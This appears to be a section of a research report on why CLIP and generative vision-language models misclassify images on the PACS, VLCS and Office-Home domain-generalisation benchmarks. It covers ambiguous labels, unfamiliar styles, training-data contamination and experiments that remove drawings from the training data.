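On PACS, CLIP misclassifies 3.9% of images and Gemini misclassifies 15.2% of those, so the two models share errors on about 0.6% of the benchmark. Gemini's total error rate is 0.7%, so CLIP also misclassifies almost every image that Gemini does, although this estimate depends on only 12 errors in the random sample. Someone looking for wrong labels or unrecognisable drawings in PACS could start with the images that both models misclassify.

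Zhang and colleagues found no consistent biases shared by different generative models, and errors were scattered across most datasets. This doesn't contradict the overlap in Han and colleagues' results, because two models can fail on the same ambiguous sketch and give different wrong answers.

### Unfamiliar styles

The three CLIP networks learned from the same 400 million image-text pairs, but accuracy on sketches rose from 79.3% with the smallest to 95.5% with the largest. A shortage of sketches in the training data therefore doesn't alone explain the smaller networks' lower accuracy. The data must have contained enough information to recognise most of these sketches, and the smaller networks didn't learn to use it.

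Part of the loss also comes from describing a sketch as a photo. *DomainVerse* (2024) tested CLIP with the domain's name in place of "photo", as in "a sketch of a dog". Its PACS average with the standard text is 94.58%, and Cho and colleagues' ViT-B/16 results average 94.6% when every image counts equally, so the two studies probably used the same network. If they did, naming the domain raised accuracy on sketches from 88.2% to 90.6%, and a more detailed description raised it to 91.8%, which removes about 30% of the errors on sketches without changing the image encoder.

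In the same comparison on Office-Home, naming the medium seems to have raised accuracy on clip art from 67.6% to 69.8% (71.4% with the detailed description) but lowered it on Art from 82.7% to 80.2%. "Art" is a vague name for a domain that mixes sketches, paintings and ornaments, so the new text may fit many of its pictures worse than "photo" did.

Cho and colleagues used artificial style words so that they didn't have to know the medium in advance. Their method learns up to about 80 of these words, each standing for a different style, then trains a classifier on combinations of them with the class names. Training uses only text. With ViT-B/16, the method reached 92.3% on sketches, slightly more than the detailed descriptions in *DomainVerse*, but it raised the VLCS average by only half a point.

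Some pictures may also be hard to classify regardless of what the model was trained on. Clip art was harder than product pictures even in Venkateswara and colleagues' same-domain tests, so a shift in style can't explain all of the zero-shot errors on clip art.

### Many similar classes

CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassifies 0.1% of PACS photographs and 10.3% of Office-Home's real-world photographs, although neither set involves an unusual medium. Much of the gap is probably because Office-Home has more classes, more similar classes, and more crowded pictures.

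The contrast is far larger for drawings. The same network scores 99.1% on PACS cartoons and 67.6% on Office-Home clip art, though the two media have a lot in common. Accuracy falls by less than one point from photographs to cartoons on PACS, which has seven classes, but by 22 points from real-world photographs to clip art on Office-Home, which has 65. A simplified drawing usually shows enough to tell a horse from a guitar, but it may well omit the details that distinguish a marker from a pen, such as the texture of the tip or the object's size relative to a hand.

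A change of style and a long list of similar classes reduce accuracy more together than either does alone. This explains why high accuracy on PACS poorly predicts accuracy on Office-Home. LLaVA, for example, scores higher than GPT-4V on PACS but 18.5 points lower on Office-Home in Han and colleagues' random samples.

Sometimes the classes overlap so much that the label is almost arbitrary. An Office-Home picture from the Art domain, labeled "Couch", shows an ornate red seat with skeletons and demons on it. GPT-4V and LLaVA both recognized the seat but answered "Chair", and GPT-4V described it as a large chair with red upholstery.

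In another Art picture, a hand holds a large pink eraser with the words "BIG MISTAKE" on it. LLaVA misidentified the eraser as a marker and the action as writing. GPT-4V identified the eraser correctly, citing the words and the traces of rubbed-out pencil. Some of GPT-4V's lead on Office-Home may come from reading text and interpreting the scene, though one example can't show how much.

### Pictures of more than one object

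Within VLCS, CLIP ViT-B/16 scores 99.9% on Caltech101 but 68.9% on LabelMe, probably because Caltech101's pictures centre on one object while LabelMe's show scenes. Style and similar classes can't explain the gap, since all VLCS images are photographs and its five classes hardly resemble each other.

CLIP seems particularly likely to lose accuracy when an image shows several objects but has only one label. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) tested it on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes labeled with every object class they contain. The images had an average of 2.9 labels, but CLIP responded to only about one object per image, usually the most noticeable. On a benchmark like VLCS, it classifies such an image correctly only if the annotator's label refers to that object.

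In one of Han and colleagues' examples from the PASCAL part of VLCS, a man sits at a table with food and wine, and the label is "chair". GPT-4V answered "person" with a confidence of 1. LLaVA also answered "person", but its explanation mentioned a man sitting in a chair, so it had evidently recognised both objects. Its answer counts as an error because someone chose the less prominent object as the label, and better chair recognition would not change that.

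A SUN09 street scene labelled "car" shows the same problem. GPT-4V answered "car", noting that some vehicles "resemble cars" although none is shown up close. Gemini answered "person" because people were walking on the sidewalk. Only GPT-4V's answer is scored as correct, but it is hard to say that GPT-4V understood the picture better.

Prompt wording affects CLIP's accuracy far more on these scenes than on drawings. When Cho and colleagues used the class name alone instead of "a photo of a [class]", ViT-B/16's accuracy on PASCAL fell from 85.9% to 73.9%, and ViT-L/14's on LabelMe fell from 70.9% to 59.3%. On PACS sketches, ViT-B/16's accuracy fell by only half a point. A plausible reason is that two classes often fit a scene about equally well, so a small change in the prompt can change which one CLIP picks.

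Han and colleagues' tests with altered images also suggest that style isn't the problem on VLCS. They made versions of the benchmark in new styles using ControlNet, which guides an image generator with an existing picture. All four models did better on these than on the originals. CLIP's accuracy rose from 80.8% to 92.4% and LLaVA's from 85.2% to 96.2%. The generator probably made the labelled object more prominent or left out some competing objects.

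### When the answer doesn't match the description

A generative model can also fail after it has recognised the object. GPT-4V labelled a PACS art painting of a skeleton playing a guitar as "person", with a confidence of 0.95. LLaVA gave the correct label, "guitar".

GPT-4V's explanation mentions the strings and tuning pegs, which support "guitar" rather than "person", so something went wrong between identifying the object and choosing the answer. This makes the picture less likely to be another case of two competing objects, even though a skeleton playing a guitar looks more like a person than like anything else on the list.

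GPT-4V was clearly wrong in two other cases. It answered "bird" for a LabelMe street scene, then explained that several people were walking on the sidewalk. For an Office-Home photograph of a chair, it answered "Table" with a confidence of 1, then said that the object was a wooden chair and that there was "no ambiguity". A user could not have detected any of these errors from the confidence scores. Han and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common this kind of error is.

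*Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (Yuhui Zhang, Unell et al., 2024) examines the broader question of why generative models often do worse than CLIP on ImageNet, even when they contain CLIP's encoder. The models held the information needed to identify a class, but could use it to answer correctly only if they had enough training data for that class. Accuracy on a class correlated strongly with how often it appeared in training. With enough classification data, generative models could match the best classifiers.

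LLaVA's results on these benchmarks fit that explanation. LLaVA-1.5's encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14-336, which Zhang and colleagues also tested by itself. LLaVA is about as accurate as the encoder alone on PACS, but 11.8 points less accurate on Office-Home. The encoder evidently extracts enough information to tell most of the 65 classes apart, but LLaVA doesn't fully use it. Dogs and horses are presumably more common than push pins and file cabinets in the data used to train LLaVA to answer questions. However, the long list of options could also lower its accuracy on Office-Home. To separate the two explanations, a tester could count how often each Office-Home class appears in LLaVA's training data and compare the counts with its accuracy on each class.

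Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for medical and molecular images. They trained a simple classifier on features from the image encoders of several open models, and it did far better than the models' zero-shot predictions. They call the problem a "mapping deficiency", meaning the model hasn't learned which features go with which category names. Their test didn't include PACS, VLCS or Office-Home, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show how much error the deficiency causes on these benchmarks.

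This explanation can't account for much of GPT-4o's remaining error on Office-Home, because GPT-4o performs about as well as the larger CLIP, or better, in all four domains. It probably matters most for older and smaller generative models.

### How much error training removes

If training on a benchmark's other domains removes an error, then the picture was recognisable and the label was learnable. The gain from fine-tuning therefore gives a rough lower bound on how much of a model's zero-shot error is avoidable. Xu and colleagues' results for InternVL3-8B, before and after their full training method, RD-MLDG, allow this comparison on all three benchmarks:

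| Benchmark | Zero-shot (%) | After training (%) | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 96.26 | 98.13 | 1.87 | 50% |
| VLCS | 85.67 | 87.03 | 1.36 | 9% |
| Office-Home | 85.10 | 91.73 | 6.63 | 44% |

Training halves the errors on PACS but removes fewer than a tenth of those on VLCS. The gains in accuracy are similarly small because PACS had fewer errors to begin with.

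The effect also varies within Office-Home, where training removes 54% of the errors on both Art and Product, 47% on Real-World and only 32% on Clipart. The model still gets 14.9% of the clip art wrong, more than twice its error rate on real-world photographs, and the domain gap shrinks only from 13.7 to 11.1 points. InternVL3-2B, which could hardly answer the questions before training, reaches 84.6% on clip art afterwards, half a point below the larger model. GPT-4o scores 85.4% with no training on the benchmark. These similar scores could mean that about 15% of the clip art is too small, too vague or too oddly labelled for any model, or that both InternVL3 models learned some of GPT-4o's mistakes, since they were trained partly on explanations it wrote.

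Training could raise accuracy by improving recognition, by making better use of what the encoder extracts, or by teaching the model how Office-Home uses its labels, so a gain alone doesn't identify the cause of the original errors. A small gain also doesn't prove that the remaining errors are unavoidable. *Domain Prompt Learning for Efficiently Adapting CLIP to Unseen Domains* (2021) reports that fine-tuning lowered CLIP's accuracy on PACS and Office-Home, but later methods improved on CLIP on both datasets.

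### Is VLCS near a ceiling?

The small gain on VLCS suggests that the labels themselves may limit accuracy. Cho and colleagues' results with invented style words are the best evidence for this. The table shows their accuracies in per cent for the same three CLIP networks:

| Domain | CLIP ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS: LabelMe | 71.2 | 71.5 | 71.1 |
| VLCS: SUN09 | 72.0 | 73.9 | 71.8 |
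| VLCS: PASCAL VOC 2007 | 86.5 | 86.3 | 86.8 |
| Office-Home average | 73.6 | 83.6 | 89.1 |

The strongest of the three networks beats the weakest by 15.5 points on Office-Home, but all three score about 71% on LabelMe. This suggests that poor recognition isn't the main problem on LabelMe, since the stronger networks should otherwise score higher. An older type of model does no worse than these networks on SUN09, where a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained on the other three VLCS collections with a method called GVRT scored 75.2%.

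Plainly wrong labels can explain only part of the errors on VLCS. If an image of a dog is labeled "chair", every good model should be marked wrong. By the formula given earlier, CLIP and Gemini both fail on the same image about 6.7% of the time, while their separate error rates are 19.2% and 16.2%. Unless one of them sometimes matched a wrong label by luck, wrong labels account for at most about seven points of either model's errors, which would put the accuracy ceiling near 93% rather than 87%.

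Images with two good answers would explain these numbers better. If a share $m$ of the images shows two listed classes, and the annotator and each model choose between them at random, each model would get $m/2$ of all images wrong, and two models would both be wrong on $m/4$. With $m$ at 35%, each model would be wrong on 17.5% of images and both on 8.8%, not far from the observed 6.7%. Real models and annotators don't choose at random, so this shows only that ambiguity *could* produce most of the error.

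Ambiguity also limits accuracy in a different way. A model that recognises every object in an image still can't predict which one the annotator chose to label, although it could learn this from labelled examples if the annotators were consistent. Domain generalisation withholds the test collection, so the model has no such examples. Li and colleagues' older networks scored about ten points higher on VLCS when their training images came from the same collection as the test images instead of the other three. At least some of the difference between collections can therefore be learned, which wouldn't be true of random labelling mistakes.

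Training on three of the VLCS collections can teach a model the wrong preference for the fourth. If a street scene is usually labelled "car" in two of them but "person" in the test collection, accuracy on the test collection falls. This may be why CoOp loses accuracy on VLCS. Xu and colleagues report only the VLCS average for their method, which could hide a loss on one collection offset by a gain on another.

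The training method may also work less well on ambiguous pictures. GPT-4o wrote the first explanations without seeing the labels, and Xu and colleagues checked them for completeness and coherence but not against the labels. GPT-4o's zero-shot accuracy on VLCS is 85.4%, so perhaps one explanation in seven led to a different class from the label that the model was learning at the same time. Later rounds keep only explanations that end in the correct label. This discards the cases where the model and the annotator disagree, which are the ones from which the model could have learned the annotators' preferences.

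Zhang and colleagues report VLCS accuracies of 97.5% for LLaVA and 94.9% for Qwen2-VL. These are the strongest evidence against a ceiling near 87%, but both are among their doubtful scores on that dataset.

VLCS's labels probably limit zero-shot accuracy, mainly on LabelMe and SUN09, but the exact ceiling is unknown. Two experiments would narrow it down. One is to train a current model on part of LabelMe and test it on the rest. If accuracy rose to 95%, the labels would be consistent, and the low zero-shot scores would reflect a labelling preference the models had no information about. The other is to have several people mark every bird, car, chair, dog and person in a few hundred LabelMe and SUN09 images, then count any marked class as a correct answer. If accuracy on LabelMe stayed near 71%, the models would be failing to recognise the objects themselves.

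## Whether the test images are new to the models

Public web data contains exact copies of some domain-generalisation test images, along with millions of drawings and paintings. Experiments on CLIP-type models suggest that the copies explain little of the models' accuracy, but that training on drawings explains much of their accuracy on drawings. Nobody outside OpenAI and Google can run such experiments on GPT-4V or Gemini. Han and colleagues tried to work around this limit by altering images and generating new ones, but the results are hard to interpret.

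### Copies of the test images and other pictures in the same style

Contamination means that the training data includes a benchmark's own test images or near copies of them. Domain coverage means that it includes other images in the same style. Suppose a model correctly labels a PACS sketch of a giraffe. If it trained on that sketch with the caption "giraffe", it might fail on a new giraffe sketch by someone else. If it trained on other people's sketches, it should do about as well on the new one, but its score doesn't show how well it would handle a style missing from its training data. If it never trained on a sketch, it must have applied what it learned from other kinds of picture, which is the ability that domain generalisation was meant to test.

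| Training data contained | Expected accuracy on new sketches | Expected accuracy in a style absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| the test sketches | unknown | unknown |
| other sketches, but no copies | high | unknown |
| no sketches | high | possibly high |

Many pictures in PACS and Office-Home came from the open web, so a program that gathers web images could have collected the same files even if nobody downloaded the benchmarks. The risk of contamination is higher for newer models, because Han and colleagues put their test cases online in 2023.

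A few copies can't inflate a score by much. If a share $d$ of the test images are copies and the model gets all of them right, its measured accuracy $A$ and its accuracy $a$ on the remaining images are related by

$$A = d + (1-d)\,a, \qquad a = \frac{A-d}{1-d}.$$

CLIP ViT-B/16 scores 88.2% on PACS sketches. If 3% of the sketches were copies of training images and the model classified all of those correctly, its accuracy on the rest would be 87.8%. If half were copies, it would be 76.4%. These estimates assume that a copy in the training data helps only with the matching test image, although a near copy could also help with similar ones.

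Information about a test domain can also leak without any training images being involved. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* points out that researchers test on the same "unseen" domains many times, so each test uses the domain that the method is supposed to know nothing about. PACS has been public since 2017, and methods that did badly on it were probably less likely to be kept.

### Guessing the training data from the scores

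High accuracy leads both Han and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues to suspect that the closed models were trained on these domains. Han and colleagues also suggest that images like those in Camelyon17, the tumour dataset, may have been missing from the training data, because all four of their models scored close to 50% on it.

Accuracy also depends on how hard the task is. Telling a guitar from an elephant is easy in almost any style, while recognising a tumour in a small patch of tissue is hard even for someone who has seen many patches.

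Han and colleagues' own results show that high accuracy is an unreliable sign that a model trained on the test images. They used an image generator to make new versions of PACS and VLCS, which they described as entirely novel domains. When every model scored above 90% on them, they wrote that these versions, too, might have been part of the training data. But pictures made for the study can't have been in the training data of models that already existed. They may have meant only that the models had trained on similar pictures, but high accuracy on easy pictures doesn't establish that either.

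### How many copies are in open training data

The best available substitute for OpenAI's CLIP is OpenCLIP, whose developers trained one version on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million image-text pairs. In tests by Teterwak and colleagues, an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 without further training scored 97.0% on PACS, 82.4% on VLCS and 85.4% on Office-Home. OpenAI's model of the same size scored 96.2%, 81.7% and 82.0% in tests by Xu and colleagues, so the two models are similar enough that evidence about one is relevant to the other.

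Teterwak and colleagues searched LAION-400M for the nearest neighbour of each test image in five benchmarks, including these three. They measured similarity by the cosine between CLIP image embeddings. They inspected the results by hand and found exact duplicates, which proves that some contamination exists but doesn't show how much.

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) reports near-duplicate rates for ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of sketches of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Of its images, 3.1% have near duplicates in LAION-400M and 0.04% have them in ImageNet's training set. For ImageNet's validation photographs, the rates are 0.14% in LAION-400M and 2.67% in ImageNet's training set. Duplicate rates of a few per cent are therefore not unique to web data.

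If near copies were responsible for the high scores on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home, accuracy should be much lower on images without a close match in LAION-400M. Teterwak and colleagues divided the test images at a similarity of 0.86 and measured the accuracy of a CLIP-type model after training it on the other domains (figures in per cent):

| Benchmark | Close match in LAION-400M | No close match |
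|---|---|---|
| PACS | 97.2 | 95.6 |
| VLCS | 74.8 | 77.4 |
| Office-Home | 86.8 | 78.3 |

The difference in accuracy between images with and without a close match in the training data is small on PACS, and on VLCS the model did better on images without one. Office-Home has the largest difference, 8.5 points. The model may have done better on the matched images there because it saw similar ones in training, or because they are easier. A plain picture of a kettle on a white background, for example, is both common on the web and easy to classify. Comparing the two groups can't separate these explanations, but retraining the model without the matching images could.

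### Removing the most similar images

Mayilvahanan and colleagues did this in their 2023 study. They first found that a CLIP model trained on LAION was right on 35% of the ImageNet-Sketch images with the least similar neighbours, and on up to 69% of those with a duplicate. To test whether the similar images caused the difference, they used ImageNet as a yardstick. For each test image $t$, they measured its similarity $s$ to the closest image in ImageNet's training set:

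$$s_{\text{ImageNet}}(t) = \max_{x \,\in\, \text{ImageNet}} s(t,x).$$

They then deleted every LAION image $x$ with $s(t,x) > s_{\text{ImageNet}}(t)$. For example, if the closest ImageNet image to a test sketch of a dog had a similarity of 0.6, they deleted every LAION image whose similarity to that sketch was above 0.6. For each test image, no remaining LAION image was more similar than the closest ImageNet image.

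To save computing time, they started with LAION-200M, a version of the collection with most of its duplicates removed, and added ImageNet's training images. They trained CLIP ViT-B/32 from scratch on each version of the data. This model needs less computation than ViT-B/16 because it divides each image into fewer, larger patches. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of ImageNet classes.

| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
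|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Without images close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Without images close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Without images close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

Removing the 8.3 million training images closest to ImageNet-Sketch lowered CLIP's accuracy on that dataset by 5.4 points. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same ImageNet accuracy, would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches. CLIP's lead over such a model fell from about 36 points to about 31, so the most similar images account for roughly 15% of the lead. Near copies are only some of the removed images and probably account for less.

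This is strong evidence that CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch doesn't come mainly from memorised test images. It's weaker evidence for PACS and Office-Home, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues didn't test. They also point out that many sketches remained in the training data. The procedure removed sketches of dogs that closely resembled a test sketch of a dog, but left sketches of other animals and objects. CLIP could have learned what sketches look like from the remaining sketches and what dogs look like from photographs.

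### Training CLIP without drawings

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) takes the next step of removing the whole style. It reports that even after the largest removal in the earlier study, at least 6.4% of the remaining images were sketches, paintings or other renditions. The paper calls this "domain contamination", which corresponds to domain coverage in this report.

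They sorted 19,000 random images from LAION-200M and 12,000 from test sets into natural images, renditions and ambiguous cases. They judged mainly by texture, counting pictures that kept fine surface detail as natural and those with flat or simplified surfaces as renditions. They then trained classifiers on the labelled LAION images and set the thresholds so that, in a validation sample, 98% of the images accepted for a category belonged there. This gave them 57 million natural images, called LAION-Natural, and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, because in several of them at least 5% of the images were from the wrong category.

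They then trained CLIP ViT-B/32 from scratch on 57 million images with different proportions of renditions. The accuracies below are averages over the cleaned versions of several ImageNet and DomainNet test sets, in per cent:

| 57 million training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| 44 million natural images, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
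| 41 million natural images, 16 million renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |

The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on a random sample. It was slightly more accurate on natural images, so poorer training in general can't explain the loss. It still did far better on renditions than guessing among hundreds of classes, so some of what it learned from photographs carried over to drawings.

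The true loss could be a little larger, because at 98% precision about a million images in LAION-Natural could be misclassified, and some of these may be drawings. It could also be smaller, because the strict threshold discarded more than half of the natural images, perhaps including many of the more unusual photographs, and their absence could have reduced transfer to drawings.

The largest training set was also only a seventh the size of CLIP's. Mayilvahanan and colleagues argue that their 2024 result should hold for larger training sets because the relative loss hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million images. This extrapolation is reasonable, but nobody has trained a full-size CLIP model on 400 million photographs with no drawings.

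The result can't be converted into a corrected PACS score. Telling a dog from six very different classes takes less information than telling it from hundreds, so a model trained without sketches would probably keep more of its accuracy on PACS. The experiment has almost no bearing on VLCS or on Office-Home's Product and Real-World domains, because their images are all photographs.

### What ImageNet pretraining shows on the same benchmarks

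Older networks provide some evidence from PACS. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* froze the features of a ResNet-50 pretrained on labelled ImageNet pictures and trained only a new final layer on three PACS domains. Accuracy on the fourth domain was 97.7% for photographs, 71.8% for art paintings, 53.8% for cartoons and 45.9% for sketches. When the whole network was trained on the other three domains, accuracy on sketches rose to 77.1%, while accuracy on photographs stayed about the same.

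The ranking matches each domain's distance from ImageNet. The paper measures this with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is larger when the statistics of two sets of images differ more. It was 128 for art paintings, 149 for cartoons and 210 for sketches. On Office-Home, fixed features were better than full retraining for every domain except Clipart, the domain furthest from ImageNet.

By the 2024 study's strict count, renditions make up at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set and at least 7.9% of LAION-200M. A lack of drawings would explain why ImageNet features were so poor on sketches when CLIP scores 88.2% without any PACS training. However, CLIP also trained on hundreds of times as many images, with captions instead of class labels, so the comparison is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it.

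Pretraining of some kind accounts for most of the accuracy on these benchmarks. Teterwak and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from random weights on the source domains alone, and it scored 36.3% on PACS, 55.2% on VLCS and 17.2% on Office-Home. The same training method starting from OpenCLIP scored 94.3%, 82.3% and 82.0%. Some of this difference comes from the network design, but four-domain benchmarks of 10,000 to 16,000 images are too small to train an accurate image classifier from scratch.

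### Images that CLIP doesn't match with their labels

Teterwak and colleagues thought that having similar images in the training data mattered less than how well the model had learned them. For example, a sketch of a horse captioned "birthday card" teaches a model little about horses. They therefore divided each benchmark by the alignment score described earlier, calculated before any further training. They removed images with extreme scores, then put those scoring above 0.21 in an "in-pretraining" group and the rest in an "out-of-pretraining" group.

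| Model (accuracies in per cent) | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP zero-shot, high alignment | 98.5 | 95.9 | 88.9 |
| OpenCLIP zero-shot, low alignment | 81.4 | 80.2 | 48.1 |
| CLIPood, trained on the other domains, low alignment | 87.2 | 80.7 | 63.9 |
| Trained on all four domains, low alignment | 92.9 | 92.4 | 61.9 |

The first two rows are weak evidence because zero-shot classification uses the same similarity as the alignment score, so images that match their correct labels poorly are almost certain to be misclassified more often.

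The names of the groups are also misleading. Teterwak and colleagues didn't check whether the low-alignment images, or others like them, were absent from LAION. In PACS and VLCS, the low-alignment group is dominated by people, and pictures of people are common on the web. In Office-Home, the group is mostly markers and toys. Low alignment could be due to a small object, an odd label or a vague class name just as easily as an unfamiliar image.

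CLIPood, a method that fine-tunes CLIP while keeping it close to its original state, gained 5.8 points on PACS's low-alignment images but only half a point on VLCS's. A model trained on 80% of the images from all four VLCS collections did 12.2 points better than zero-shot, which fits the earlier explanation that the collections label crowded scenes differently. On Office-Home, accuracy was only 61.9% even after training on the test domain, so unfamiliar styles can't be the main reason for those errors.

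### Making CLIP forget a domain

Retraining CLIP for every question is expensive, so some researchers try to remove a domain from a finished model. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* describes an attempt to make CLIP ViT-B/32 forget DomainNet, which has six domains and 345 classes. During training, a small added classifier tries to tell DomainNet images from random noise, while CLIP's image network adjusts itself to make them indistinguishable. CLIP also continues to train on 595,000 ordinary image-text pairs to preserve its general ability. A control model received only this ordinary training (accuracies in per cent):

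| Test images | Original CLIP | Control | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet clip art | 64.3 | 67.0 | 53.0 |
| DomainNet sketches | 57.9 | 57.2 | 45.5 |
| DomainNet photographs | 80.5 | 80.7 | 73.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 32.3 | 31.5 | 30.7 |
| ImageNet | 54.2 | 52.0 | 48.8 |
| Average of 33 other datasets | 51.1 | 49.7 | 45.5 |

Unlearning lowered accuracy on DomainNet's sketches by 11.7 points compared with the control, but on ImageNet-Sketch by only 0.8. CLIP seems to have lost something specific to DomainNet rather than forgotten sketches as a style, since forgetting the style should have lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch more. It also seems to have lost some general ability, because accuracy on the 33 other datasets fell by 4.2 points. The unlearned model is therefore a poor substitute for one that never trained on drawings.

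*Approximate Domain Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports more selective forgetting. When CLIP was made to forget sketches in a smaller version of DomainNet, its accuracy on them fell from 72.5% to 20.6%, while its accuracy on clip art and paintings changed by less than one percentage point. On Office-Home, forgetting real-world photographs reduced accuracy on them from 81.3% to 55.5%. The paper suggests that photographs may be harder to forget because they dominate CLIP's training data, but does not test this directly.

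Selective forgetting doesn't measure how well CLIP would recognise sketches if it had never trained on any, because the method is designed to lower accuracy on the chosen domain. A more aggressive version could lower it further, and the 20.6% could be well below what a model trained only on other styles would achieve. Of these designs, only training without the domain from the start, as in the LAION-Natural experiment, measures this directly.

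### Is wide coverage a legitimate route to robustness?

A defender of the zero-shot scores could accept these findings and still call the models robust, because someone who needs to sort sketches wants a model that recognises them, and training on sketches is a sensible way to get one. Researchers withheld the test domain to measure transfer between domains, not because they thought it would produce better classifiers.

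The LAION experiments support this reply. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues replaced 13 million of the 57 million natural images with renditions, accuracy on renditions rose by 23 points and accuracy on natural images fell by less than one point. They also found that models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so learning from photographs can partly make up for limited coverage of renditions in the training data.

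I expect most users of these models to find this convincing for ordinary sketches, cartoons and clip art. The difficulty is with pictures that the web may not cover, such as a museum's woven maps or a factory's images from a new kind of sensor. The museum and the factory can't look up whether GPT-4V trained on anything similar. They also can't rely on a high PACS score, because it may reflect practice with familiar styles rather than transfer to unfamiliar ones.

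The 2024 study suggests that a model's robustness depends on whether its training data covered the kind of image it is tested on. The model trained only on natural images was as robust as the others on unusual photographs, but much less robust on renditions. Its robustness to one kind of shift therefore didn't extend to the other.

The experiments haven't established what kind of coverage a model needs. It may need sketches of dogs to recognise a sketched dog, or sketches of other animals may be enough if it also trained on photographs of dogs. In the second case, a modest amount of data in a new style would also help with classes missing from that data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues raised this question in 2023, but removing only near matches or the whole style can't settle it. An experiment could remove sketches of half the classes from the training data and compare accuracy on sketches of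 both halves.

### Adding noise to familiar pictures

To create shifts of their own, Han and colleagues first added Gaussian noise, random variation in the brightness or colour of each pixel, to images from PACS, VLCS and Office-Home. Then they produced pictures in new styles with ControlNet. These are the Office-Home accuracies, calculated from the counts of correct and usable answers and given in per cent:

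| Model | Original images | Gaussian noise | ControlNet images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 77.8 | 74.1 | 72.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 70.3 | 68.3 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4V | 88.8 | 87.4 | 75.5 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 92.2 | 92.1 | 79.4 |

Noise had little effect on accuracy. On Office-Home, CLIP lost 3.7 points, GPT-4V lost 1.4 and Gemini lost about 0.1. Only CLIP's loss exceeds two standard errors if we treat the samples as independent. On PACS and VLCS, no model's accuracy changed by as much as one point, if we take GPT-4V's original VLCS accuracy to be 80.9%.

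Noise of this strength evidently hid little that the models needed. A test at several strengths would show where accuracy starts to fall. Noise also leaves the shapes, colours and composition of a picture largely intact, so a model that had memorised a photograph might still recognise the noisy version. The test therefore doesn't rule out contamination.

### Generating pictures in new styles

ControlNet can keep the outline of a chair from the original picture while changing its surface and surroundings. On Office-Home pictures generated this way, GPT-4V lost 13.3 points and Gemini 12.7, compared with 8.4 for LLaVA and 5.6 for CLIP. The stronger models may have depended more on familiar images, but the differences could also reflect which answers are missing, how the researchers chose the source images, or how the generator changed the objects.

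CLIP and LLaVA each have 1,800 usable answers for the generated Office-Home pictures, while Gemini has 1,615 and GPT-4V only 1,238. If Han and colleagues sent all 1,800 pictures to every model, CLIP, the oldest model, would rank first with 72.2% of all 1,800 classified correctly, followed by Gemini with 71.3%, LLaVA with 61.8% and GPT-4V with 51.9%.

That ranking is probably unfair to GPT-4V. It has even fewer usable answers on the generated PACS pictures, 739, although it got 98.9% of those right. Usage limits are a likelier cause of the failures than difficult images, because the easiest set has the most failures. Still, with so many answers missing, GPT-4V's accuracy on the full Office-Home set could be anywhere between 51.9% and 83.2%. At the upper end, it would have lost 5.7 points, about the same as CLIP. The claim that it lost more than CLIP depends on the missing pictures being roughly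 as hard as the others, which is plausible but unproven.

Han and colleagues took the source images from domains where GPT-4V had done well, which may also have affected the comparison. If this only means they preferred these three benchmarks to the medical ones, it does little harm. If they chose particular domains within Office-Home, such as product pictures, the original accuracies in the table are the wrong baseline, because they come from a random sample of all four domains. Since unusually good results are partly luck, selecting by GPT-4V's earlier success would also make its later results more likely to fall.

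Then there is the possibility that the generator spoiled some pictures. Suppose it made the labelled object unrecognisable in a share $q$ of them, and that a model got all of these wrong but kept its original accuracy on the rest:

$$\text{new accuracy} = (1-q) \times \text{original accuracy}.$$

To match the results, $q$ would then have to be 7% for CLIP, 12% for LLaVA, 14% for Gemini and 15% for GPT-4V. The last three are close enough that one cause could explain most of their losses. A model that starts at 92% accuracy loses more points on spoiled pictures than one that starts at 70%, because it would have got more of them right.

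CLIP doesn't fit the pattern as well, possibly because some image generators use CLIP themselves, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues note of DALL-E 2. If the generator in this test used CLIP to interpret class names, its images would tend to be easier for CLIP to classify.

Han and colleagues' separate tests on CLIP's errors help check whether some of the generated images were spoiled. By the earlier formula for shared errors, CLIP and Gemini both misclassified about 3% of the original Office-Home images and about 12% of the generated ones. For CLIP and GPT-4V, the share rose from 5% to 11%. Images that nobody could label would cause this increase, but so would images that are merely hard. The unlabelable images can't make up more than about 11% of the generated set unless the models sometimes guessed their labels correctly.

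On the other two benchmarks, the generated pictures were easier than the originals:

| Model (accuracies in per cent) | PACS original | PACS generated | VLCS original | VLCS generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 96.1 | 99.2 | 80.8 | 92.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 98.2 | 99.6 | 85.2 | 96.2 |
| GPT-4V | 96.9 | 98.9 | 80.9 | 93.2 |
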